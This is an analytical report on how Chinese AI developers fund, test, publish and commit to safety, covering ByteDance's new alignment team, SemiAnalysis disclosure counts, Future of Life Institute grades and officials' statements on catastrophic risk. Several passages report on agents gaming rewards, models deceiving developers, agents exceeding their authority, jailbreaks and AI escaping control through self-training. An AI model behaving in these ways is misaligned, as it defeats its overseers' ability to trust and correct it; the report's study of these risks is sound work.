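The study's sales figures may be more relevant to safeguards. Z.ai made 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' infrastructure, and its postings list government bodies and state-owned companies as target clients. These customers may want a model that keeps their data private and does what they ask, and they have little reason to pay Z.ai to watch for misuse by strangers. MiniMax earned around 70% of its revenue from consumer products such as its companion app Talkie, so it has more reason to worry about harm to its users.

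### Safety teams at ByteDance and Alibaba

Direct figures on safety staff are scarce. The clearest comes from ByteDance, whose AI research unit, Seed, announced in October 2026 that it would recruit ten researchers for a new Alignment & Preparedness team. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls this a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. The Chinese newspaper The Paper reported that no other frontier lab in China had a standalone safety and alignment department.

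Ten new positions would add only about 0.4% to ByteDance's AI staff. The divisions that made up its AI organisation had nearly 2,500 employees in early 2025, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*. The new department will have more than ten people, however. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the existing Responsible AI team and some employees from the Chat team will move into it.

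The department is meant to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as agents that exceed their authority. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes an internal email promising continued investment in safety tests, protective systems and monitoring. Seed also says, so far only in a recruitment advertisement, that the team will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it will be spending far more than simple refusal tests require.

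ByteDance could have afforded such a department much earlier. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to spend about $5.5 billion on Chinese AI chips and $6.8 billion on training capacity overseas. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says* (2025) notes that ByteDance called the total incorrect. Even a tenth of it, though, would have been more than ten times Z.ai's revenue that year. ByteDance also does not seem desperate to beat its rivals every time. Its chief executive told staff in August 2026 that the company would "accept falling behind in the short term" to develop its own models properly, according to KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*.

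Something other than the budget must therefore have changed by October. Seed's explanation is that safety now determines whether companies can deploy capable models at scale. This commercial reason applies most directly to agents, since a customer won't give an agent access to its systems if the agent might exceed its instructions. Refusing requests for help with pathogens does much less for sales. The department is responsible for both kinds of safety, and its first results will show which gets more attention.

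A department's name can also be misleading. In August, ByteDance reportedly formed a separate AI data and safety department under a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as sourcing, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Such a department could remove hazardous biology from the data, but the report doesn't mention this.

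The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba divides its safety work between the Qwen team, which works on the model, and Alibaba Group's security team. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes an Alibaba report on its alignment methods, attacks on its own models and content-screening tools. Because the screening tools do not come with the published weights, Alibaba could employ many safety staff and still do poorly when CAISI or anyone else tests a downloaded Qwen model.

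### Whether content moderators count

Chinese internet companies also pay people to find and remove forbidden content, and some of this work carries over to AI. Counting this work as safety spending makes a company's safety effort look much larger but does not increase its spending on preventing misuse.

Much of the moderation would be needed even if the companies didn't train language models, because ByteDance has to police videos and Tencent has to police messages. Only moderation of a model's training data and answers belongs in a comparison of AI safety budgets, and the companies' published accounts rarely list it separately.

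The 2025 national standard's minimum requirements are also modest. A company has to write up to 3,000 test questions, judge at least 1,600 answers and check 4,000 items of training data by hand. If each question takes five minutes to write and each answer or item takes two minutes to check, one person could do this work in about 11 weeks. Training the model to pass and monitoring a public service take more work, but the written tests alone would not take up all of a start-up's safety staff's time.

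Some of this work could also help prevent misuse. Staff who ban abusive accounts could ban would-be hackers too, although the company would have to hire a few biologists and security experts to write the rules. Alibaba or Tencent could easily afford that, so where such work is missing, its absence looks more like a choice.

### Safety funding outside the companies

American developers can use outside organisations that specialise in finding weaknesses. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. China has fewer such independent groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI identified 28 key safety research groups in 2026, 20 of them at universities. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says that independent researchers have "basically no money".

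Chinese law makes it hard to bring in foreign money. A foreign nonprofit must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Domestic donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the published figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety. An older Sixth Tone article cites Concordia AI's finding that the state had not yet made a major investment in safety research.

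This shortage affects rich and poor companies alike, so it could help explain why even Alibaba lags. But a company with money can pay for outside tests, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813. ByteDance says it will seek independent testing. According to Corvino, commercial safety providers in China depend on customers willing to pay, so there may be few providers partly because developers don't seek their services.

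### Do richer companies do better?

The available comparisons don't show that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have clearly better safeguards than the start-ups, as they should if money were the main obstacle. The Future of Life Institute scored Alibaba at 0.87 and the start-up Z.ai at 0.88 on a scale where a C is worth 2. DeepSeek's score of 0.47 fits the money explanation somewhat better. These scores cover safety practices in general, and Z.ai's may be higher because it answered the institute's survey and Alibaba did not. The institute did not grade ByteDance or Tencent, but Concordia AI's biological risk indices for 2025 worsened for Tencent and not for the smaller DeepSeek and MiniMax.

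The pattern is similar outside China. Meta is far richer than any start-up but got a D+. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has ample money and doesn't have the Chinese companies' trouble buying chips.

A start-up with a hundred engineers still has to choose between working on safeguards and working on its next model, and Alibaba's failure to spend doesn't prove that Moonshot could have spent more. A shortage of chips may also limit large Chinese companies, even those with plenty of money. But these companies have enough chips to run products for hundreds of millions of people, and Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, which more chips alone would not change.

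The start-ups will soon provide a better test. Z.ai had been a listed company for only five months when it released GLM-5.2, which was probably too little time to build robust safeguards. If its safeguards were weak because it was short of money, its models should become much harder to jailbreak during 2027. If they don't, while the company keeps hiring and releasing stronger models, a shortage of money will be a poor explanation for Z.ai's weak safeguards too.

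## Published safety results, research papers and commitments

Outsiders can rarely see how much a company spends on safety, but they can see what it publishes. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported how often Chinese developers publish safety test results. It examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, another start-up. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

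| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently came with some safety information that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific model.

According to the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a safety result counted only if the company published findings on harmful answers, jailbreaks, refusals, privacy or dangerous capabilities and tied them to a particular version of the model. For 16 models, companies published the findings only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after 59 days, so findings published 42 days after launch can miss most of the period when a model is its company's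 best.

Few of the results dealt with misuse. Of the nine documents available at launch, only four described how safely the model behaves, and only three covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. Antipov reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. However, Z.ai's model card for it gives no refusal rate.

### What the percentage depends on

The 857 releases average about 95 per company, far more than the number of major models any of them has made. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, with extra versions for coding or images, and SemiAnalysis probably counted many of these separately. A company that released a model in ten versions and published safety tests only for the largest would score 10%, even though it had tested its main product.

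But variants can't account for most of the missing results. Even if only 100 of the releases were important (about 11 per company over nearly six years) and all 31 results belonged to them, only 31% would have a published result, and only 9% would have had one at launch.

The age of the models doesn't explain the low publication rate either. Models from 2021 and 2022 lower the rate, because few developers anywhere published safety tests then. But 93% of the sample's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no published results, and almost all reasoning models date from late 2024 or later. Antipov calls this the most noticeable gap, though the figure for the whole sample is slightly worse.

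Private tests are a bigger problem for the count, since SemiAnalysis could not see them. Companies need such tests to file a public chatbot with the CAC, so the 813 releases without disclosure probably include many models that passed an official assessment. If companies published the assessment reports, SemiAnalysis's percentage would rise sharply, but readers would learn little about misuse because the standard behind the reports has no questions on weapons or hacking.

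Once a company has run a test, publishing the result costs almost nothing. A shortage of money could explain why a start-up never tested its model, but not why it tested the model and did not publish the results. It is more likely to have withheld them because they were embarrassing, or because neither regulators nor customers asked to see them.

SemiAnalysis didn't apply its measure to American developers, so its figures can't show how far China lags. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish long safety reports with their main models and would surely do better than 1.1%. But American companies also release small models and minor updates, and counting each of these as a separate release would lower their rates too.

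### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The AI Safety Index, published by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, benchmark results and a survey answered by five of the companies, including Z.ai.

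Seven experts then graded each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and is the only member based in China.

The overall scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table gives them beside the grades in the four domains most relevant to published safety work:

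| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
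| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The institute concludes from the spread of failing grades that inadequate safety is a global problem. This fits the view that a few strict American companies are the exception. By this measure there are three, because Google's score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's.

However, the grades are a poor guide to how a model responds to dangerous requests, because a company can document its safety work well and still have weak safeguards, or the reverse. Google has the third-best score, but FAR.AI could jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply. Grok 4.7 refused most of SecureBio's dangerous biology questions, even though xAI received a failing grade.

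The differences between domains are more informative. Z.ai and Alibaba failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and trials of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. They did best in current harms, where they beat Meta. That domain includes four sets of safety benchmarks, but also privacy, watermarking and military use, so Meta may have lost marks for things unrelated to refusals. Still, one would expect moderate marks in current harms and an F in risk assessment from companies that follow the CAC's rules. The same grades would also fit a belief that catastrophes are remote.

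Alibaba got a better grade than the much smaller Z.ai in only one domain, governance. Reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave.

Z.ai's overall grade fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to D-, and DeepSeek's fell from D to F. Yet Concordia AI found in spring 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving. Some of the fall in grades may be due to indicators the institute added on incidents and military use. The institute's evidence also predates the most visible changes at Chinese companies, which were GLM-5.3's staged release, Moonshot's removal of hacking data and ByteDance's new safety department.

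### Credit for obeying the law

The Future of Life Institute advises all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework and replace "passive deference to regulation" with their own safety research. It says their ratings mostly reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. The reviewers gave some credit for what Chinese law requires, but they think developers of highly advanced AI should do more.

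The index may still give legal compliance too little weight. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. Companies earn credit in that domain for signing the European Union's code of practice, endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, answering the institute's own survey and reporting under a G7 process, although China is not in the G7. None of the ten covers filings with the CAC. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblower protection. A company could do everything the CAC asks and gain nothing in either domain.

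A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all six domains count equally and that Z.ai received Anthropic's grades in these two, a B+ in place of a D for information sharing and a B in place of an F for governance:

increase in Z.ai's score ≈ (3.3 − 1.0)/6 + (3.0 − 0)/6 ≈ 0.88

Z.ai's score would double to about 1.76, between Meta's and Google's. About half of its gap with Anthropic therefore comes from domains that have little to do with whether a model helps an attacker. The rest comes mainly from risk assessment and safety frameworks, where Z.ai's low grades are harder to attribute to the index's design.

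American companies also respond to regulation. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese law sets no such deadline, so some of what looks like American initiative may be legal compliance. But companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first published policies to September 2023.

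### Promises at Seoul and at home

Some Chinese companies have promised to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including China's Z.ai, agreed to set out how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about them. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count in 2025, 12 companies had published such a policy.

None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* after the July 2025 Shanghai AI conference. Compliance was also patchy among signatories from other countries. In July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai to publish a safety framework.

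A shortage of money is a weak excuse for not publishing a safety framework. The companies that had published one included Magic, a small American start-up, and Cohere, a Canadian company much smaller than Google or Microsoft. A few people can write a framework in weeks. Carrying it out costs more because the company has to run the tests it describes, and a start-up might avoid publishing promises it can't afford to keep. But it could still publish a modest framework, so this concern hardly justifies having none after two years.

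In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that closely followed the Seoul text. An industry alliance under CAICT organised the commitments. Companies renewed them at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers points out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

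DeepSeek's absence from the lists of signatories looked worse in 2025 than it does now, because the company has since commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813. Commissioning an assessment is more concrete than signing a commitment, which suggests that the lists are poor evidence of which companies take misuse seriously.

It is also unclear who would check whether the signatories keep their commitments. The second round of signing took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that was formed in February 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the association had no dedicated staff or budget in 2025 and mainly represented China in international discussions.

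American companies have also broken or weakened promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed limits. Outsiders noticed because those companies had published detailed policies, and they could compare the new versions with the old. Z.ai and Alibaba have published nothing comparable, so outsiders would have little basis for noticing a similar retreat.

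### Standards as the state's job

Labenz attributes the missing frameworks to Chinese companies' view that safety standards are the government's responsibility. Some evidence supports this. CAICT already tests models and, according to ChinAI, issues certificates to companies that take part. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which the authorities had started building by July. A company that expects official tests has good reason not to write its own, since it might soon have to replace them.

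The domestic commitments of 2024 are a problem for the explanation that companies held back from publishing safety frameworks to avoid overstepping. CAICT is a government body, and its alliance got companies to sign promises modelled on those made at Seoul. A company that then published a framework would hardly have been overstepping, since a state body had encouraged the promise. Companies may still have been deferring to the state if they decided it wanted only their signatures and didn't care about the details, especially if nobody in government followed up.

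Deference is an even less convincing reason for not publishing test results, because a company can report how often its model refuses questions about pathogens without setting a standard for anyone. It could use CAICT's questions for the test.

So far, the state has also left large gaps in safety testing. Antipov notes that developers of advanced models face no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities. Chen says the new state-led benchmark addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems matter to ordinary users but have little to do with attackers.

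Officials have been far more specific about AI adoption than about misuse. A government plan calls for new AI-enabled devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Companies that follow the state's priorities therefore have numerical targets for adoption but none for preventing misuse. Deference to the state would then explain weak safeguards only in part, because it doesn't explain why officials chose these priorities.

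### The growth of Chinese safety research

Concordia AI counted 57 papers by Chinese researchers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up about 58% from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. Two months of data are weak evidence of a trend, since researchers often hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. Part of the rise may also reflect the growth of AI research as a whole.

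The total also depends on what counts as a Chinese safety paper. Concordia AI's earlier dataset, covering April 2023 to May 2024, included papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It was limited to research on frontier models, mostly large general models and AI for science, and left out many relevant papers on smaller models. If the newer counts use the same rules, they understate the amount of Chinese safety research, but they may also include some papers that Chinese researchers wrote with colleagues abroad.

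Most of this research happens outside the companies that sell the leading models. Universities host most of the key research groups on Concordia AI's list, and at most eight groups belong to companies, state laboratories or other organizations. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-authored about a tenth of the papers.

The growth is good evidence that Chinese scientists are interested in safety and that the country has people who understand it. A developer in Beijing can hire graduates from these university groups or pay them for advice. A shortage of suitable staff may still hold back the start-ups, because researchers who can write a paper about jailbreaks don't necessarily know how to run filters for millions of users.

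### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. A developer that tests its models against both can strengthen its safeguards before a model becomes too dangerous to release.

The two organisations applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models, using Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, and published the results. AI Frontiers says that Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on models that deceive their developers, on AI that carries out research by itself, or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese testers were moving closer to American and British ones in the risks they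 studied and the methods they used.

The framework is also evidence against the idea that Chinese organisations feel they must wait for the government. The state-backed laboratory released it to coincide with the Shanghai conference, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports. The laboratory evidently didn't expect officials to object. A private company might be more cautious, but it could have adopted the laboratory's framework instead of writing one. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

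### From research to commercial models

Safety research can reach products quickly when a problem affects their users. For example, AI Safety in China reports that Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a financial technology company, wrote a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. The Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to audit OpenClaw's security, and researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability along with a patch. All this work protects users and their systems from attack, but it does much less to stop a user who wants an agent to attack somebody else.

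DeepSeek has a similar incentive to study reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. In October 2026, AI Safety in China covered the company's methods for reducing this in agents. An agent that does this is a bad product, so the research is commercially worthwhile even if DeepSeek has no interest in catastrophic risk. Refusing to help a would-be poisoner has no similar commercial benefit.

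Z.ai may be investing the most in safety. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a billion-dollar investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The newsletter ranks this and the staged release of GLM-5.3 among the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer. A billion dollars is more than nine times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, so the money would have to come from investors or be spread over many years.

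Interpretability is also an unusual choice of field. Concordia AI's study of papers up to May 2024 found that Chinese researchers did less work on interpreting frontier models than on other areas of safety. Interpretability could help against misuse, for example by detecting from a model's internal activity that it is working on something dangerous. It could equally help Z.ai find out why a model makes mistakes in code. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed that Z.ai's investment has not yet produced safeguards that hold up under attack.

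In the second half of 2026, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, and Moonshot published a test of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Both are closer to what was missing from SemiAnalysis's count. Moonshot's results came out around the model's launch in October, too late for the count. Start-ups paid for both publications, so the larger companies can't plausibly say that such work is too expensive.

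## What developers, scientists and officials say about catastrophic risk

Z.ai has published no safety framework, but in a 2026 survey it told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and controllable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Z.ai said it had not published the plan because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were still uncertain.

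Statements about catastrophic risk could help show whether Chinese developers have weak misuse safeguards because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, but many of these statements concern losing control of AI rather than people misusing it. A company that feared loss of control would test its models for deception and monitor its agents. It might still let a model answer a would-be poisoner's questions, because the model would be doing what its user asked. A developer has a direct reason to train its models to refuse weapons questions only if it worries about misuse.

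### Z.ai's survey answers

Z.ai described one safety team, the Safety Center, with ten or more technical staff who work on preventing jailbreaks, building filters and controlling the online service. A team that size is large enough to train basic refusals, but probably too small to make every new model robust at the pace Z.ai released them in the summer of 2026. The institute had asked companies to separate such product safety work from longer-term research, and Z.ai listed no longer-term research.

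Z.ai evidently knows about biological misuse. It says that when its own employees use its models, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse operate while the model is running. The company also keeps records of these conversations for at least 30 days and analyses them for harmful use. None of these measures cover people who download GLM.

Z.ai's emergency plans also work only for its own service. Z.ai said it had tested returning to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, held a live drill and set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks.

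The survey also asked whether companies had tested their models by training them to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai apparently ran such tests only for deception and autonomy, not for biology, chemistry or cyber offence. OpenAI said it had run no such tests for GPT-5.5, whose weights are private. Z.ai has more reason to find out what an attacker could train its models to do, because it publishes their weights.

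This choice of tests suggests that Z.ai took loss of control at least as seriously as weapons. It might also reflect a shortage of biologists, although a company that builds coding models probably has people who can test for cyber offence. Z.ai gave its answers before it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it may have run more tests since.

Nobody outside Z.ai has checked its answers, and the company knew that the institute would use them to grade it. Its admissions that it had no published framework and had tested few dangers are therefore more credible than its assurances, since it gained nothing by admitting either.

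### What company leaders have said

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has taken a stronger public position than most of his American counterparts. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Yet according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), in November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Many researchers fear that AI might escape human control through self-improvement, though a model that trains itself is not necessarily superintelligent.

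DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, long said very little in public. The Future of Life Institute found no discussion of extreme risks by him in the evidence it gathered up to June 2026. But it also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so his silence was weak evidence of what he believed. Liang had given a safety warning by October 2026, as Thorbecke noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Another DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, had told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, mainly because machines would take people's jobs. These concerns have little to do with whether models refuse to help with weapons.

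The institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. But it counted four research papers relevant to such risks that Alibaba had published by the end of May 2026, compared with none from Z.ai or DeepSeek and 46 from Anthropic. Alibaba therefore ranks above Z.ai on published research, although Z.ai would rank well above Alibaba on its leaders' statements.

The institute did not assess ByteDance, so its findings don't show whether the company has expressed concern about catastrophic risk. ByteDance's hiring for its new safety department is better evidence of concern than a leader's speech would be, because hiring costs money.

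Moonshot's promise about the cyber abilities of its open weights deals directly with misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company also defended open weights, arguing that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The promise covers only hacking, so Moonshot could keep it even if its models answered dangerous questions about pathogens.

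### A practical outlook

Several visitors and Chinese experts say that China's AI community thinks less about superintelligence than America's does. In October 2025 Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told an American podcast that Chinese developers focused more on useful applications than on when AGI would arrive or on AI rapidly improving itself (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*). Graylin and colleagues heard Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and describe it as one of several long-term goals.

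Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of human extinction. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also considered *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about superintelligence, "too political", according to Cognitive Revolution. The conversation shows a difference in professional habits more than in beliefs, because people can take a risk seriously without estimating its probability.

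Tse also described a survey of the Chinese public taken after ChatGPT's release. Respondents accepted that AGI might threaten human existence but still wanted to develop it, because they thought people could largely control the risk. If developers share this view, they might put less effort into safeguards even though they accept the danger. But the survey is only indirect evidence of what developers think, because it polled the public.

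If anything, a practical outlook should make developers more concerned about misuse. Nobody needs AGI to get help breaking into a company's network or instructions for making a poison. A developer that finds superintelligence too speculative to plan for could still make its current model refuse such requests. Scepticism about AGI therefore explains the limited research on loss of control much better than it explains weak refusals.

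Chinese companies' outlook is also changing. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 their leaders were openly discussing AI that improves itself, which Tencent's chief AI scientist called "a very plain idea". The companies now seem to jacquesthibs to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

### The 45-degree principle

The best-known Chinese idea about AI safety comes from Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. In a 2024 speech he proposed that safety should rise in step with capability. On a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, progress would follow a line at 45 degrees:

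increase in safety ÷ increase in capability = 1

There is no agreed unit for either quantity, so the principle is more useful as a direction than as a measurement. It also doesn't include a way to close an existing gap. A developer that starts 20 points below the line and improves by 10 points on both scales is still 20 points below it.

A less capable model needs less protection, so a developer that is catching up has to add safeguards as its models improve. Labenz thinks Chinese safeguards are visibly weaker than the models' capabilities require, and Cognitive Revolution reports that the people he met in Chinese AI did not much dispute this. They seem to agree with foreign testers that their safeguards lag behind their models, so a lack of awareness in China is unlikely to explain the gap.

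An official at China's economic planning agency praised Zhou's 45-degree principle at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). But Zhou's laboratory has little power over commercial developers. Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the Shanghai conference report by Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release, and little sign that its test results automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

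### Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe

Some Chinese scientists are as worried about loss of control as their Western colleagues. Zheng Nanning, an engineer, briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. In July he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The same month Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with Geoffrey Hinton and others. It called for red lines on AI behaviour and warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, so the concern is not limited to universities.

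Fewer prominent warnings are about misuse, but they come from influential people. At the 2025 conference, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, said that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered this significant because CAICT tests models and helps write standards.

Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that if someone removes a model's safety training by fine-tuning, the model could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials and so increase the risk of bioterrorism, according to AI Safety in China. This is the main danger of publishing a biologically capable model's weights.

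Another Chinese team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions, concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. In their test, PACEbench, models attacked several connected machines with real defences. Seven leading models solved some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as the firewalls that protect websites.

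That conclusion was reasonable for the models tested, but it was outdated within a year, when Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's capabilities. Developers who relied on such results in 2025 could have neglected cyber safeguards, honestly believing they were not yet necessary.

### How CAICT ranks the risks

In November 2025 CAICT published a method for prioritizing AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave the highest priority to severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they are likely but less severe. AGI becoming self-aware or escaping human control got medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely soon.

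Multiplying severity by likelihood might put these risks in a different order. If an AGI accident had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. It would be hard to justify ranking that below leaked customer data. CAICT's method gives extra weight to existing risks, although CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

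This ranking is often the clearest evidence that Chinese institutions regard catastrophe as remote, but it is weak evidence of how they view misuse. CAICT's tests of coding models show that it took cyberattacks seriously. Its report omitted chemical and biological weapons only four months after CAICT's head had warned about them, which AI Safety in China calls surprising. CAICT must have known about the risk, so it may have left the subject to another agency or decided that it had too little evidence.

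Three days later, in a white paper on arms control, the central government described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on biological weapons and cyberspace did not mention risks from AI. The government may have singled out chemicals more for diplomatic reasons than because it considered them more dangerous, since China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety.

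### Xi's speeches

On 8 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". According to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), his tone has shifted from suggesting that AI might go wrong to suggesting that it already is.

Nine days later, in the Shanghai speech where he also encouraged open source, Xi called on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI under human control. He ended by saying that governments must keep improving their measures against loss of control.

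The meaning of "loss of control" in Xi's speech is uncertain. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, explains that Chinese officials have used similar language about the state's control over technology, people's control over AI and the safe running of industrial machinery. Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" clearly refers to humanity's control over AI, and has appeared in Chinese policy documents since 2021.

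Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. She doubts it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Xi may have meant only that AI systems could behave unpredictably.

Xi's words on malicious use relate more directly to safeguards, but he did not say which uses he meant or what developers should do. A regulator could cite the passage to demand tests of how models answer questions about weapons, or stricter controls on online fraud. Sheehan expects people throughout the system to use Xi's words when they argue over regulation and apply for research money. The speech therefore strengthens the position of Chinese officials who want misuse tests, even if Xi was thinking of something else.

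### From "fearmongering" to human survival

In September 2026, fears of AI destroying humanity spread in Silicon Valley, and China rejected what it saw as fearmongering. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate worry was people using AI to tear society apart. A government with that worry would take misuse seriously, but it would think first of rumours, fraud and unrest. It could tighten content rules without stopping models from answering questions about viruses.

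Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on what it called an "intelligence explosion". The essay warned that AI could then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

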